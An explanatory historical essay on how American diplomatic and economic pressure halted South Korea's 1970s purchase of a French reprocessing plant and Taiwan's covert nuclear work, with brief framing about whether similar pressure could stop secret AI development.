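# How US pressure ended secret nuclear weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan, and whether the same could work for AI

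## What did South Korea and Taiwan need for a bomb, and why did they want one?

South Korea and Taiwan both secretly worked towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War while relying on the United States for their defence, but neither built a bomb. The United States found out and pressed both to stop. Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from the early 1960s until his assassination in 1979, suspended the South Korean project in December 1976, although some related research went on. Chiang Ching-kuo, who led Taiwan as premier and then as president for most of the 1970s and 1980s, made a series of promises to Washington between 1976 and 1978. Taiwan broke them, and its program ended only in 1988.

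Political scientists call the stronger state in such a relationship, which provides protection, the patron, and the weaker state that depends on it the client. American policy towards both clients was a form of coercion, the use of threats to make a government change course. Coercion usually needs to come with assurance, a promise that compliance will bring continued protection or other benefits rather than further punishment. The pressure ended covert weapons work without the use of force, so the two cases also bear on the newer problem of whether one government could stop another from secretly developing advanced AI.

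Four institutes did most of the work. In South Korea, the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), part of the defence ministry, ran the weapons and missile effort under the code name Project 890, while the civilian Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) tried to buy nuclear plants from abroad. In Taiwan, the military Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology (CSIST) housed the original program, and the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) ran the reactor and laboratories. INER was civilian mainly in name. It shared a site and a security perimeter with CSIST, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a country guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

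### From reactor to weapon

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the natural 0.7 per cent. Both countries worked mainly on plutonium, which hardly exists in nature and has to be made in a reactor.

Almost all natural uranium is uranium-238. When a uranium-238 atom captures a neutron inside a running reactor, it begins to change into plutonium-239. A National Academies Press volume explains that the plutonium in fuel removed after a short time is almost pure plutonium-239, while fuel left in longer builds up heavier isotopes, which are less suitable for weapons. In principle, any reactor can be used to make plutonium for a bomb. Albright, Berkhout and Walker (1997), in *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996*, point out that certain research reactors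 make this much simpler because they burn natural uranium, are easy to refuel, and use graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

The used fuel contains little plutonium. *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor* (Glaser and Miller, 2011) uses a plutonium-to-uranium ratio of 0.0004, or about 400 grams of plutonium per tonne of uranium. The fuel is also so radioactive that people can handle it only by remote control behind thick shielding. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Technicians can do this on a small scale in a hot cell, a shielded room with remote handling equipment, but a regular supply of plutonium for weapons requires something closer to a factory.

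Chemists then turn the separated plutonium into metal and shape it into a core. In an implosion device, conventional explosives around the core squeeze it from all sides at once, setting off a runaway chain reaction. This requires precise explosive charges and a lot of computation. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011), citing a declassified CIA study, reports that by mid-1975 ADD had separate groups working on warheads, high explosives and computer codes. About fifty scientists and technicians worked on warhead design but apparently made little progress.

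The last requirement was a way to deliver the bomb. ADD assigned far more people to this work, over 250 by mid-1976, and set out to rebuild the American Nike-Hercules missile to hit targets up to 350 kilometres away. Taiwan eventually settled on an attack aircraft that would carry the bomb in a modified fuel tank, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*.

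Outsiders had their best chance to intervene at the reprocessing stage. Reactors had obvious civilian uses, and a government could pass off explosives tests as ordinary military research. A reprocessing plant, by contrast, was a large, specialised purchase from one of a few European firms, whose governments Washington could approach directly. The civilian case for a plant was also weak. In December 1972 American officials told Taiwan that one would be uneconomic and difficult to inspect (Burr, 1999, *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*).

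The plant mattered so much because of its scale. An official of Taiwan's atomic energy authority claimed that INER's "hot laboratory" could produce only about 15 grams of plutonium a year, and the Taipei Times (1999) repeated the figure. If it was accurate, and a bomb takes about six kilograms, the laboratory would have needed about 400 years to produce enough for one. The United States estimated that the plant South Korea was negotiating to buy from France could have separated 20 kilograms a year, enough for about three bombs.

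### What safeguards and the NPT covered

Safeguards are accounting and inspections, mainly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. They cannot physically stop it. A reactor under safeguards still produces plutonium, and a reprocessing plant under safeguards still separates it, so a government could build up a stock legally and later expel the inspectors. Because the plutonium would already be separated, other countries would have little time to react.

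Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear states agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on their nuclear material, but they may still reprocess or enrich for peaceful purposes. South Korean diplomats cited this in arguing that their country was as entitled to reprocessing technology as Japan. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, partly because Canada had made ratification a condition of a reactor sale. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, suggests that Park may have expected to take the early steps under cover of membership, but that he could not have completed a weapon without renouncing the treaty and causing a crisis with Washington.

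Taiwan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and international bodies stopped treating Taiwan as a state. IAEA inspectors kept visiting under an arrangement that included the United States, but the agency was under pressure to cut even its low-level contacts with the island. US officials warned in 1972 that a reprocessing plant would need constant inspection, which might force the agency to break off contact completely.

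Washington had once treated safeguards as sufficient. In 1967 the US embassy in Taipei suspected that a reactor West Germany planned to sell Taiwan would be used for weapons research, and it wanted to block the sale. The State Department replied that the suspicion did not matter as long as the contract included IAEA safeguards. By the end of 1972 the department was opposing a reprocessing plant for Taiwan even though the plant would be under safeguards.

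### How much plutonium could Taiwan's reactor make?

For most of this history, the reactor at issue was the Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR). Canada sold it to INER in 1969, and it started up in April 1973. It ran on natural uranium, used heavy water and produced 40 megawatts of heat. India used the same model to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

Its yearly output is easy to estimate. The physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak give a rule of thumb, which the blogger Milan quotes in *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*: a natural-uranium reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Albright and colleagues use the same reasoning as a formula:

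yearly plutonium = thermal power × share of the year at full power × 365 days × grams per megawatt-day

If the TRR ran for the equivalent of 270 full-power days a year, or 74 per cent of the time, as Glaser and Miller assume for Dimona, its 40 megawatts would give 10,800 megawatt-days. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that is about 10.8 kilograms a year. The more careful conversion factors for heavy-water reactors, 0.9 grams in one source and 0.96 in the other, lower this to between 9.7 and 10.4 kilograms. That is enough for about two bombs a year at five kilograms each, and somewhat less than two at six kilograms. The operating rate makes the largest difference, since a reactor that ran only half the time would yield about seven kilograms a year, or one bomb.

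This agrees well with what American analysts expected before the reactor started. In November 1972, after the State Department had asked about Taiwan's nuclear plans, the CIA completed a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment of a single urgent question. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) reports the estimate's findings that the TRR would be able to produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but that technical limits made Taiwan unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. Both the estimate and the calculation above describe plutonium inside used fuel, which must be reprocessed before the plutonium can be used in a bomb.

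Taiwan bought roughly 100 tonnes of uranium from South Africa between 1972 and 1974. Glaser and Miller calculate that a 40-megawatt reactor optimised for weapons would consume about 24 tonnes a year, so Taiwan had enough fuel for about four years.

The analysts were more guarded about Taiwan's intentions. They believed that Taiwan meant "to develop the capacity to fabricate and test a nuclear device" (released document, quoted in Taipei Times, 2007). But they doubted that its leaders would go on to test or stockpile weapons, since a bomb might provoke Beijing and alienate Japan and the United States. This approach is now usually called hedging, which means keeping the skills, equipment or materials that would make it faster to build a weapon later, without deciding to build one. Hedging is hard to confront because much of it is legal and there may be no decision to discover.

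### Why South Korea wanted the option

Money and technical skill were becoming less of an obstacle for countries of this size. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74*, US intelligence agencies judged in 1974 that the spread of nuclear weapons would depend mainly on political considerations. In both Seoul and Taipei, the main political consideration was the fear that the United States would withdraw its protection.

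North Korean attacks gave Park good reason to worry about who would defend South Korea. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul, and days later the North's navy seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. Washington negotiated for almost a year to get the crew back. In 1969 North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft, and President Richard Nixon prepared a strike but did not retaliate. That year he also announced what became the Nixon Doctrine, under which Asian allies were to take on more of their own defence.

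Following this doctrine, the Nixon administration decided early in 1970 to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. The 7th Infantry Division left in 1971. Park objected strongly, not least because South Korean soldiers were fighting alongside the Americans in Vietnam. In 1971 Nixon also approached China without consulting Seoul, which raised the worry that he might deal with North Korea in the same way.

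Historians disagree about which of these shocks mattered most. The researcher Se Young Jang, whom Burr cites, treats the troop withdrawal as a major catalyst. Hayes and Moon call North Korean aggression the most potent influence in one place and rank the opening to China first in another. Historians may never be able to settle the question from South Korean records, because it is unclear what happened to Park's papers after his death.

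The fall of Saigon in April 1975 came too late to explain Park's decision to pursue a bomb, though it may well have hardened his resolve. One physicist at ADD, helped by an explosives technician, had been working on a weapon design since 1972, and Park formally authorised that part of the program in December 1974. The decision also doesn't seem to have come from careful strategy. The CIA found that no one in Seoul had written a study of the arguments for and against nuclear weapons, and Hayes and Moon conclude that Park wanted them more for political and symbolic reasons than for military ones.

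### Why Taiwan wanted it, and who objected

Taiwan's program was older. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, badly shook Chiang Kai-shek, who was Chiang Ching-kuo's father and Taiwan's president until he died in 1975. He told American officials that Taiwan could be "wiped out in one attack", and, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, they found him obsessed with the idea that the US deterrent would not prevent such an attack. Taiwan then founded CSIST. In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with good contacts in the security services, told the US embassy that Chiang was personally driving a weapons project, over the objections of a vice minister of defence who thought it impractical.

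The physicist Wu Ta-you received the military's proposal, the Hsin Chu Program, for review in the summer of 1967. He had just arrived from the United States to advise Chiang on science. *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* (Wu 1988) reproduces his report. The plan called for a heavy-water reactor, a plant to make the heavy water and a plant to separate plutonium, which the West German firm Siemens offered to build for 120 million dollars. Wu expected the cost to exceed 140 or 150 million, while Taiwan's foreign exchange reserves were a few dozen million. He also thought Taiwan lacked the scientists it needed, and that a separation plant under military control would arouse suspicion abroad. He advised Chiang to buy the reactor alone, accept IAEA terms and put a civilian committee in charge.

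Wu raised the objections about cost, staff and foreign suspicion in the 1967 text. In a note he added in 1988, perhaps partly with hindsight, he argued more broadly that Taiwan was too small to survive a nuclear exchange and that having nuclear weapons would invite attack.

By Wu's account, Chiang accepted every recommendation, and people at CSIST began calling Wu a traitor. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwans Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* credits him with stopping one of Taiwan's most direct attempts at a weapon. The same institute's later history says he failed to slow the program, and Wu himself wrote that his advice "had no impact on the actual development that followed". These assessments are compatible, because Chiang dropped the package but his officials then pursued its parts one at a time. In 1969 they ordered the Canadian reactor and asked the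 United States for a reprocessing plant, which the Nixon administration refused. They also began work on their own small reprocessing facility and on a fuel plant with twice the capacity the reactor needed.

Taiwan's program was under way before its worst diplomatic setbacks, so fear of abandonment cannot explain why it began, as it can for South Korea's, but it helps explain why it continued. The United States cut military aid from 30 million dollars a year to 7 million in 1970, and Chiang Ching-kuo complained to the US ambassador that confidence in American dependability "had been seriously diluted". Taiwan lost its UN seat in 1971. In February 1972 Nixon went to Beijing and agreed to withdraw US forces from Taiwan gradually. Troop numbers there fell from about 8,000 to 2,584 by 1975.

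The reactor started up in the middle of this retreat. A few weeks earlier, the US embassy reported that Taiwan treated the reactor as a military secret and that an admiral who was deputy director of CSIST controlled it directly. The embassy also reported that people were already commenting on the apparent lack of any research program for it.

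## How did the United States stop South Korea's purchase of a reprocessing plant?

American suspicion of South Korea began with little evidence. On 30 July 1974 Philip Habib, the departing US ambassador in Seoul, reported a "visceral feeling" at the embassy that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. He conceded that the feeling rested only on signs that Koreans were thinking more independently about defence and increasingly doubted American commitments. His one specific piece of evidence came from an official in the foreign ministry's treaties office, who had disclosed that the defence ministry and the Korean CIA both opposed ratifying the NPT.

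Burr shows from declassified cables that firmer evidence arrived over the next six months. In August, American diplomats at the IAEA reported that South Korean experts were looking into reprocessing technology in Western Europe. In November, Canada's ambassador told Richard Sneider, Habib's successor, that the South Koreans were "anxious" to buy a research reactor. Richard Lawless, a junior officer in the embassy's CIA station, discovered that the Blue House had an office for the weapons project. Early in 1975 he noted that "something is clearly afoot," according to the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions*.

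On 20 November 1974 two State Department officials sent an "alert report" to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. They wrote that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, and that Seoul was negotiating with France for a plant to separate plutonium. They thought South Korea could have weapons by 1980 if it broke its safeguards. Nine days later a French diplomat met the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and confirmed the negotiations, as well as a parallel sale to Pakistan. By 2 December the embassy saw a "strong presumption" that Seoul had decided on the first phases of a weapons program.

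US intelligence agencies then concluded, in a joint study dated 24 January 1975, that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years. This was a looser estimate than the one Kissinger had seen in November. The CIA was still withholding the whole study when Burr published the cables in 2017, so nobody outside the government could check why the estimate had changed. On either estimate, the United States had found the program years before South Korea could have a bomb, and before the French plant existed.

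### Lining up the suppliers

In March 1975 the State Department told the embassy that its aim was "to inhibit to the fullest possible extent" any South Korean work on a nuclear explosive or a delivery system. Sneider agreed with the aim but advised against "pussy-footing" and recommended a "direct, early, and firm" approach. The department preferred to determine its legal rights and talk to the other suppliers before asking Seoul to give up the plant.

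American officials gave Seoul a written interpretation of the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement under which Washington could veto the reprocessing of any fuel used in American-built reactors. Seoul accepted this interpretation in the summer, a substantial concession because a senior South Korean official had just told the Canadian ambassador that the plant would process American fuel. But the veto applied only to fuel, so it could not stop the plant itself. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a set of State Department papers from that summer, includes a warning that Seoul could build the plant anyway and eventually find spent fuel elsewhere.

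Canada had its own reasons to help. Publicity about the Canadian reactor behind India's 1974 test had embarrassed the Canadian government, which was now negotiating to sell CANDU power reactors to South Korea. American officials thought it was easier to divert plutonium from these heavy-water reactors than from American ones. Canada made ratification of the NPT a condition of the sale. In February 1975 a Canadian diplomat told the US embassy that Park had decided to ratify "largely because of Canadian pressure". South Korea ratified the treaty in April, although its defence ministry and intelligence service had earlier objected. Canada also insisted that nobody reprocess fuel from its reactors without its consent.

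Canada also dropped talks on the research reactor. Hayes and Moon describe another plan that failed around the same time, for a small Belgian plant that would make fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium. The CIA believed the plant could have yielded enough plutonium for one weapon a year. The United States and Canada used their hold over the financing of South Korea's power reactors to make KAERI abandon the plan.

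France, the plant's supplier, could have wrecked the US campaign, but it cared little about the sale. Bertrand Goldschmidt, its representative on the IAEA's board, told the Americans that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". His government would not object if Seoul cancelled, as long as someone repaid the French firm, Saint-Gobain, for its costs to date. American officials put these at roughly four million dollars. They expected South Korea to pay, since it stood to lose reactor credits worth about sixty times as much.

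These were side conversations during a larger negotiation. From late 1974 the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain, Canada, West Germany and Japan discussed common rules for nuclear exports, first bilaterally and then at meetings in London. This arrangement became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By the autumn of 1975 the seven countries had agreed to use special restraint in selling sensitive technology such as reprocessing, and to encourage plants shared by several countries instead of national ones.

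The new rules would not have stopped the sale by themselves. France and West Germany had resisted anything stricter, and American officials recognised that a French plant under safeguards might well comply. In a memorandum published by the Wilson Center (2011), National Security Council (NSC) staff pointed out that if Seoul cancelled the French contract, it could buy a plant from West Germany under the agreed guidelines, and Washington would then find it harder to interfere. The London meetings were useful mainly because they brought American, Canadian and French officials together at the right time.

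### Seoul refuses

At the start of July, the State Department was ready to ask South Korea to cancel the purchase, but Kissinger rejected the proposal. His officials guessed that he did not want to put "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally". Saigon had fallen two months earlier, and Park had just told the press that South Korea would exercise its nuclear option if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella, the promise to defend South Korea with American nuclear weapons.

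Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the NSC staff had a different complaint. They wrote on 8 July that the State Department had assumed, without argument, that Washington could keep the nuclear dispute separate from the defence relationship. They also doubted that cancellation would settle much, because South Korea's "basic incentives" would remain and it could find another supplier or build its own plant. The State Department largely agreed on this second point. The July paper that Habib and colleagues resubmitted in August predicted that Park would continue the program, "probably on a more covert and delayed basis". The officials who designed the campaign thought the delay was worthwhile even though success might make the program more secret.

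Kissinger approved the approach in August. The matter was somewhat urgent because France planned to submit a safeguards agreement for the plant to the IAEA before the next suppliers' meeting in September. Sneider asked the science minister, Choe Hyung Sup, to cancel the purchase, and several days later repeated the request to the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong. Choe "expressed surprise" and called the plant a "learning tool". Officials at KAERI said they needed it for training and would accept nothing less.

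Sneider, who had wanted to be firm in March, now hesitated. In a State Department (1975) cable of 4 September, he reported the deputy prime minister's warning that further pressure would probably cause a very serious confrontation with Park. Senior South Korean officials were so afraid of Park's reaction that they had not yet told him of the American request. Sneider noted that South Korea was "a long way" from a nuclear capability, that the United States could monitor the plant, and that Park had given Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger personal assurances the month before. He preferred to wait for the official answer and then look for a compromise.

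On 8 September, South Korea refused to cancel the purchase. Lho told Sneider that the plant was for "study and research purposes" and that South Korea would lose its credibility with France if it canceled. Sneider replied that Seoul was risking the American loan for its next reactor.

The comparison with Japan angered the South Koreans most. Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France and had not yet ratified the NPT, while South Korea had. Choe took the American demand to mean that Washington did not trust his country, and Sneider came to see trust as a "critical issue". American officials replied that Japan had made its plans years earlier, when the economics of reprocessing looked better, and that it had a far bigger nuclear industry. Sneider was the frankest, saying that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone dividing the two Koreas, and that a plant in South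 Korea would alarm China, the Soviet Union and North Korea.

None of this answered the charge of unequal treatment. The Americans were indeed applying a stricter rule to South Korea, because of its location and because they believed it was working on a bomb. They could state the first reason openly, but the second came from secret intelligence. Because of this suspicion, South Korean offers of inspection did not satisfy them either. When a science ministry official promised to open the plant to American inspectors, Myron Kratzer of the State Department told him that the United States was less worried about safeguards than about having a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea.

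In October Robert Ingersoll, Kissinger's deputy, raised the matter with South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon. Hahm argued that the plant was too small to produce material for weapons. The Americans replied that they estimated it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs, if it ran without interruption. Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating" and said it "might be necessary" for Seoul to cancel if Washington insisted.

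The 20 kilograms was the most the plant could produce, and only with a steady supply of spent fuel. That summer, South Korea's first power reactor was still waiting for fresh fuel. But the exchange was about what the plant could do, and Hahm had no reply on that point.

But he could not speak for Park. On 23 October Lho told Sneider that his government had decided it was "impossible" to cancel "at this stage". American officials later established that Park himself had taken part in the decision.

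### What Washington threatened, and who said it

Up to this point the Americans had made only one specific threat, presented as a prediction that Congress would probably oppose financing for Kori II, the second American-built power reactor that South Korea was buying. The Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, had proposed a loan of $132 million and another $117 million in credits and guarantees. In June Thomas Rees, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, wrote to the bank that his members would probably find the financing "most inadvisable" unless South Korea agreed not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its exclusive control. In August Sneider's instructions allowed him to say that Congress would probably refuse, but required him to stay non-committal about any other American response.

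After the October refusal, Washington had to choose how to respond. On 18 November, Habib and Lord (1975) sent Kissinger a set of options in *Korean Reprocessing*. Washington could accept the plant, with American access and limits on how much plutonium it held, or ask Park for a moratorium of a few years. Alternatively, it could strengthen its opposition and bring in Canada and France, with or without asking the French to cancel the sale.

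Sneider favoured a moratorium of two or three years, along with a hint to Park that the Americans understood his interest in eventually having a weapon. Habib and Lord rejected the hint because it would seem to condone the bomb and would invite Park to ask for more. They also doubted the inspection option. American inspectors had visited Israel's reactor at Dimona under constraints that weakened the arrangement until Washington gave it up. Inspectors in South Korea might likewise end up vouching for a program they did not believe was peaceful.

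The State Department's scientific bureau dissented. Its officials thought Park might not have firmly decided to build a weapon and might only be developing the ability to build one later. They asked how far, in that case, the United States could legitimately go in pressing a member of the NPT to abandon a small plant that was apparently consistent with peaceful use. The department's intelligence bureau answered that the plant was essential to a weapon either way. The dissenters seem to have judged Park's intentions fairly well, since the CIA concluded in 1978 that he had decided in late 1974 only to acquire the capacity for a bomb, as "a precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk".

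Most of the officials involved wanted to press harder, partly because they detected "an element of bluff" on the Korean side. They suspected that Seoul expected the Americans to back down, and the CIA later found evidence for this. Blue House staff had noticed that the United States kept giving Israel military aid despite suspicions about its nuclear work, and they concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean capability too.

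Kissinger chose "strengthened opposition" on 2 December 1975, while travelling in China with President Gerald Ford. American diplomats would go to the prime minister first and to Park if that failed. The talking points that Habib and Lord had drafted contained three warnings:

- If South Korea went ahead, the administration would itself withdraw its request to Congress for the 249 million dollars in Kori II credits.
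- The United States would not authorise South Korea to reprocess American-supplied fuel.
- Going ahead "could seriously affect" future nuclear cooperation between the two governments.

Under the memorandum, the United States would still honour its existing fuel contracts and let private nuclear trade continue, and the approach did not include "threats to our political and security relationship". But the talking points called for the ambassador to say that if others thought South Korea could separate plutonium independently, this "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". A South Korean official could easily hear that as a threat, and Hahm had already warned his government in the autumn that the French contract endangered more than nuclear trade.

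Sneider made the connection to the alliance explicit. He saw the prime minister on 8 December. Habib, who was visiting Seoul, then pressed Park's chief secretary, and on 10 December Deputy Prime Minister Nam gave Sneider a discouraging account of the first reactions. Sneider cabled Washington the same day that the economic and technical arguments were unlikely to carry much weight in Seoul. He wrote that whoever next spoke to Hahm should make it "indelibly clear" that going ahead would damage the whole range of security and political relations, not just nuclear support. He suggested putting this positively, as an appeal to preserve and even strengthen the relationship.

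Within a week, on 16 December, he delivered the message himself, asking a vice minister to find out from the prime minister whether South Korea was prepared to jeopardise its "vital partnership" with the United States, in political and security matters as well as nuclear ones. Kissinger was vaguer in his instructions of 19 December, which appear in the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975). He wrote that Seoul had to decide whether to risk the American offer of assistance and the two countries' "mutuality of interest".

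In a later account, Hayes and Moon, drawing on a study by Sung Gul Hong, write that Washington threatened to rupture the security alliance. The December 1975 cables support a milder claim. A senior ambassador put the alliance in question, with Kissinger's general backing, but in the passages quoted here he did not mention withdrawing troops or renouncing the defence treaty. A harsher threat may have followed in 1976. Hayes and Moon report that American officials directly told their counterparts in the Blue House and cabinet that the project threatened the alliance itself, before the whole project stopped that December. They also report that the US military delivered a threat early that year to cut off support for South Korea's nuclear power program.

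### The contract falls

The vice minister who met Sneider on 16 December brought a list of questions. He wanted to know whether the United States would provide technology and capital for a commercial fuel factory, when and where it would set up a regional reprocessing centre, and what South Korea's role would be. He also wanted to know whether it would train Korean engineers, guarantee enrichment services for future reactors and lend money to buy them.

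Sneider saw three possible explanations. The South Koreans might want a face-saving way to cancel on technical grounds, without a confrontation involving Park. They might be seeking more concessions. Or they might be stalling and hoping to show that the American offers were empty. He recommended answering as positively as possible, since there was little to lose. Park's chief secretary had assured him that Seoul would take no final step on the French purchase until it had studied the reply.

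Kissinger was wary of being drawn into a negotiation. He told Sneider to go to Park as soon as possible if Seoul did not agree to cancel the purchase, and to avoid long technical discussions with lower-level officials. Washington was willing to give Park something to save face, including help with a fuel factory, but before discussing details it wanted an assurance that he would abandon the reprocessing plant. Kissinger also told Sneider not to try to shut French firms out of the rest of the South Korean market, because France was cooperating and he did not want it to suspect that the United States had a commercial motive.

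In a State Department (1976) cable of 14 January, Sneider reported Nam's claim that the South Korean government had come a "long way" towards reversing its position. The science minister now accepted that a national plant would be prohibitively expensive. But Nam expected more than one round of talks with the American team due on 22 January, and he asked Sneider not to push too fast. Sneider refused, saying that one visit should be enough and that there would be no further discussions until Seoul decided to cancel.

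Nam's larger worry was Canada, which had become much firmer about the French plant. The deadline for signing the CANDU agreement was 26 January, four days after the Americans arrived. Nam warned that if Canada refused to sign, there would be a "very severe reaction" in the Blue House, and Park's staff would blame Washington. Sneider answered that Canada acted for its own reasons and was a commercial rival of the United States. His answer was true but left out that Kissinger had approved a plan in December to ask Canada for a complementary approach.

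South Korea ended its negotiations with France that month. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

It is still unclear how much Seoul was resisting and how much it was bargaining. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes a view among some scholars that Park's government was willing to give up the plant in return for compensation, had indicated this before January, and held back its decision while it discussed compensation. The December list of questions fits this view well, but the events of the autumn are harder to reconcile with it, since Sneider found officials too frightened to raise the subject with Park, and Park then took part in a flat refusal. The government may have meant to keep the plant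 in October and become willing to trade it for compensation by December.

The documents that might settle the question are missing or closed. When Burr published the cables, records of some talks with Korean and French diplomats from around December 1975 were still partly or wholly classified, as were the nuclear portions of the record of Schlesinger's August 1975 meeting with Park. *US Department of State Cable, ROK Reprocessing Plant* (1976), which concerns the agreement between Washington and Ottawa, is public only in heavily redacted form. Park's papers may not have survived. Historians therefore know much less about what Park's ministers told him than about what the Americans told the ministers.

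### How far Project 890 had got

After losing the French plant, South Korea had no prospect of getting plutonium from France, but ADD continued its weapons project, Project 890, for another eleven months.

ADD's executive vice president ran the project. More than 250 people worked on missiles, about fifty on nuclear warheads, and a smaller team on chemical warheads. The CIA judged in a 1978 report, quoted by Hayes and Moon, that the nuclear designers "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence". ADD exaggerated what it could do in order to protect its budget. Among its staff, a group in Taejon claimed it could build long-range missiles, but a group in Seoul doubted it. The CIA also found that nobody had worked out who would control the weapons once they were built.

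The missile team made more progress. By May 1976 it had nearly finished an initial design that kept only the control surfaces and part of the hydraulic system of the American Nike-Hercules. Tests in the middle of that year confirmed that ADD could cast a modern solid propellant on a reduced scale. It could do this because it had bought the manufacturing technology from a French company after Washington objected to its purchase of a propellant plant from Lockheed, the American aerospace company. The United States did get a promise to limit the missiles' range to 180 kilometres, about half of what ADD had wanted.

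According to the CIA, South Korean officials who had gone along with the project began to organise against it in late 1975, just as American pressure peaked. They came from the economic planning board, the electricity company, the foreign ministry and the Blue House, and they were most concerned about the danger to the alliance with the United States. The CIA counted O Won-chol, Park's senior secretary for heavy industry, among them, but Hayes and Moon point out that other historians believe he protected the project and helped hide it from the Americans.

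Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976. ADD had not yet built a prototype missile, and its warhead designers had made little progress in two years. The CIA thought that this poor record and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb had strongly influenced his decision, along with American pressure. Hayes and Moon give more weight to American demonstrations of military support. The suspension was not final, since the missile engineers were back at work by September 1977.

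## What did Taiwan promise between 1976 and 1978?

American officials repeatedly found signs of weapons-related work in Taiwan, protested and obtained a promise, and then found something new, sometimes within months. The promises grew broader as Washington tried to rule out whatever it had just discovered.

Something similar had happened earlier, in 1973. That January the State Department heard that Taiwan had signed a contract for a reprocessing plant with Uhde, a West German firm. Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's atomic energy authority, had called the plant small, but the department had information that it could handle fifty tons of fuel a year, about twice what the TRR would have used even if run purely for weapons. American diplomats objected in Bonn and Taipei. Uhde pulled out under pressure from the West German foreign office, and on 8 February Foreign Minister Shen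 Chang-huan told the US ambassador that Taiwan had decided against the purchase. Burr leaves open whether Taiwan gave in to the Americans or dropped the plan because it had lost its supplier.

In March, Cheng discussed the affair with Richard Sneider, a State Department official who later confronted Seoul as ambassador. According to a State Department cable, Cheng claimed that he had known nothing about the plant until American officials asked him in December, and that a laboratory director had been pricing one. He also told officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission that the hot laboratory then under construction would produce about 300 grams of plutonium a year, twenty times the 15 grams he gave on another occasion. Even at 300 grams a year, the laboratory would have needed twenty years to make enough for one bomb. Sneider suggested that an American team visit Taiwan, and Cheng was receptive.

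By the time the team arrived in November, Washington had learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about another reprocessing plant. The team told Shen it had picked up hints that some people in his government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open, and warned him that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea of acquiring a plant. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat and a member of the team, would not "guarantee" that nobody would nudge the government towards weapons work. He advised Washington to go straight to Chiang Ching-kuo if anything suspicious came up again.

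Shen's assurance did little to reassure American analysts. In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan ran its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years, the Taipei Times reports. The civilian case for reprocessing remained weak. The State Department cable *ROC Nuclear Development Program*, sent between the 1973 visit and the next confrontation, notes that Taiwan's first power reactor would not start until 1977 and that Taiwan would not have much spent fuel before the mid-1980s.

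### 1976: a promise about reprocessing

In the summer of 1976, American embassies reported that Taiwan was again negotiating with European firms for a reprocessing plant. Rudolf Rometsch, who ran the IAEA's safeguards division, had meanwhile inspected the TRR and the buildings around it. His findings made American officials suspect that Taiwan was secretly working on reprocessing at INER and had perhaps diverted fuel rods.

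The suspicion soon became public. Edward Schumacher of the Washington Post interviewed Rometsch, and the paper ran his story under the headline "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel". Rometsch told American diplomats that he had suggested only that a pilot plant in Taiwan could eventually reprocess fuel. Shen dismissed the coverage as "wild reports" and repeated that Taiwan would not build nuclear weapons, but Burr notes that Shen hedged his denial about reprocessing.

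The State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret program at INER to acquire reprocessing technology. On 4 September it sent Ambassador Leonard Unger the text of a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, insisting that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. It also told him not to express satisfaction with any assurances he received, because the United States would keep checking.

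Taiwan answered within days, promising in a note of 12 September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Unger then met Chiang, then premier, and pressed him about a pilot plant. Chiang was evasive at first but then agreed to "discontinue" the work. On 17 September, Unger's embassy reported a public statement by Chiang and his cabinet that Taiwan had no intention of developing nuclear weapons or obtaining reprocessing technology. The government added that it did not want to use such weapons to kill other Chinese.

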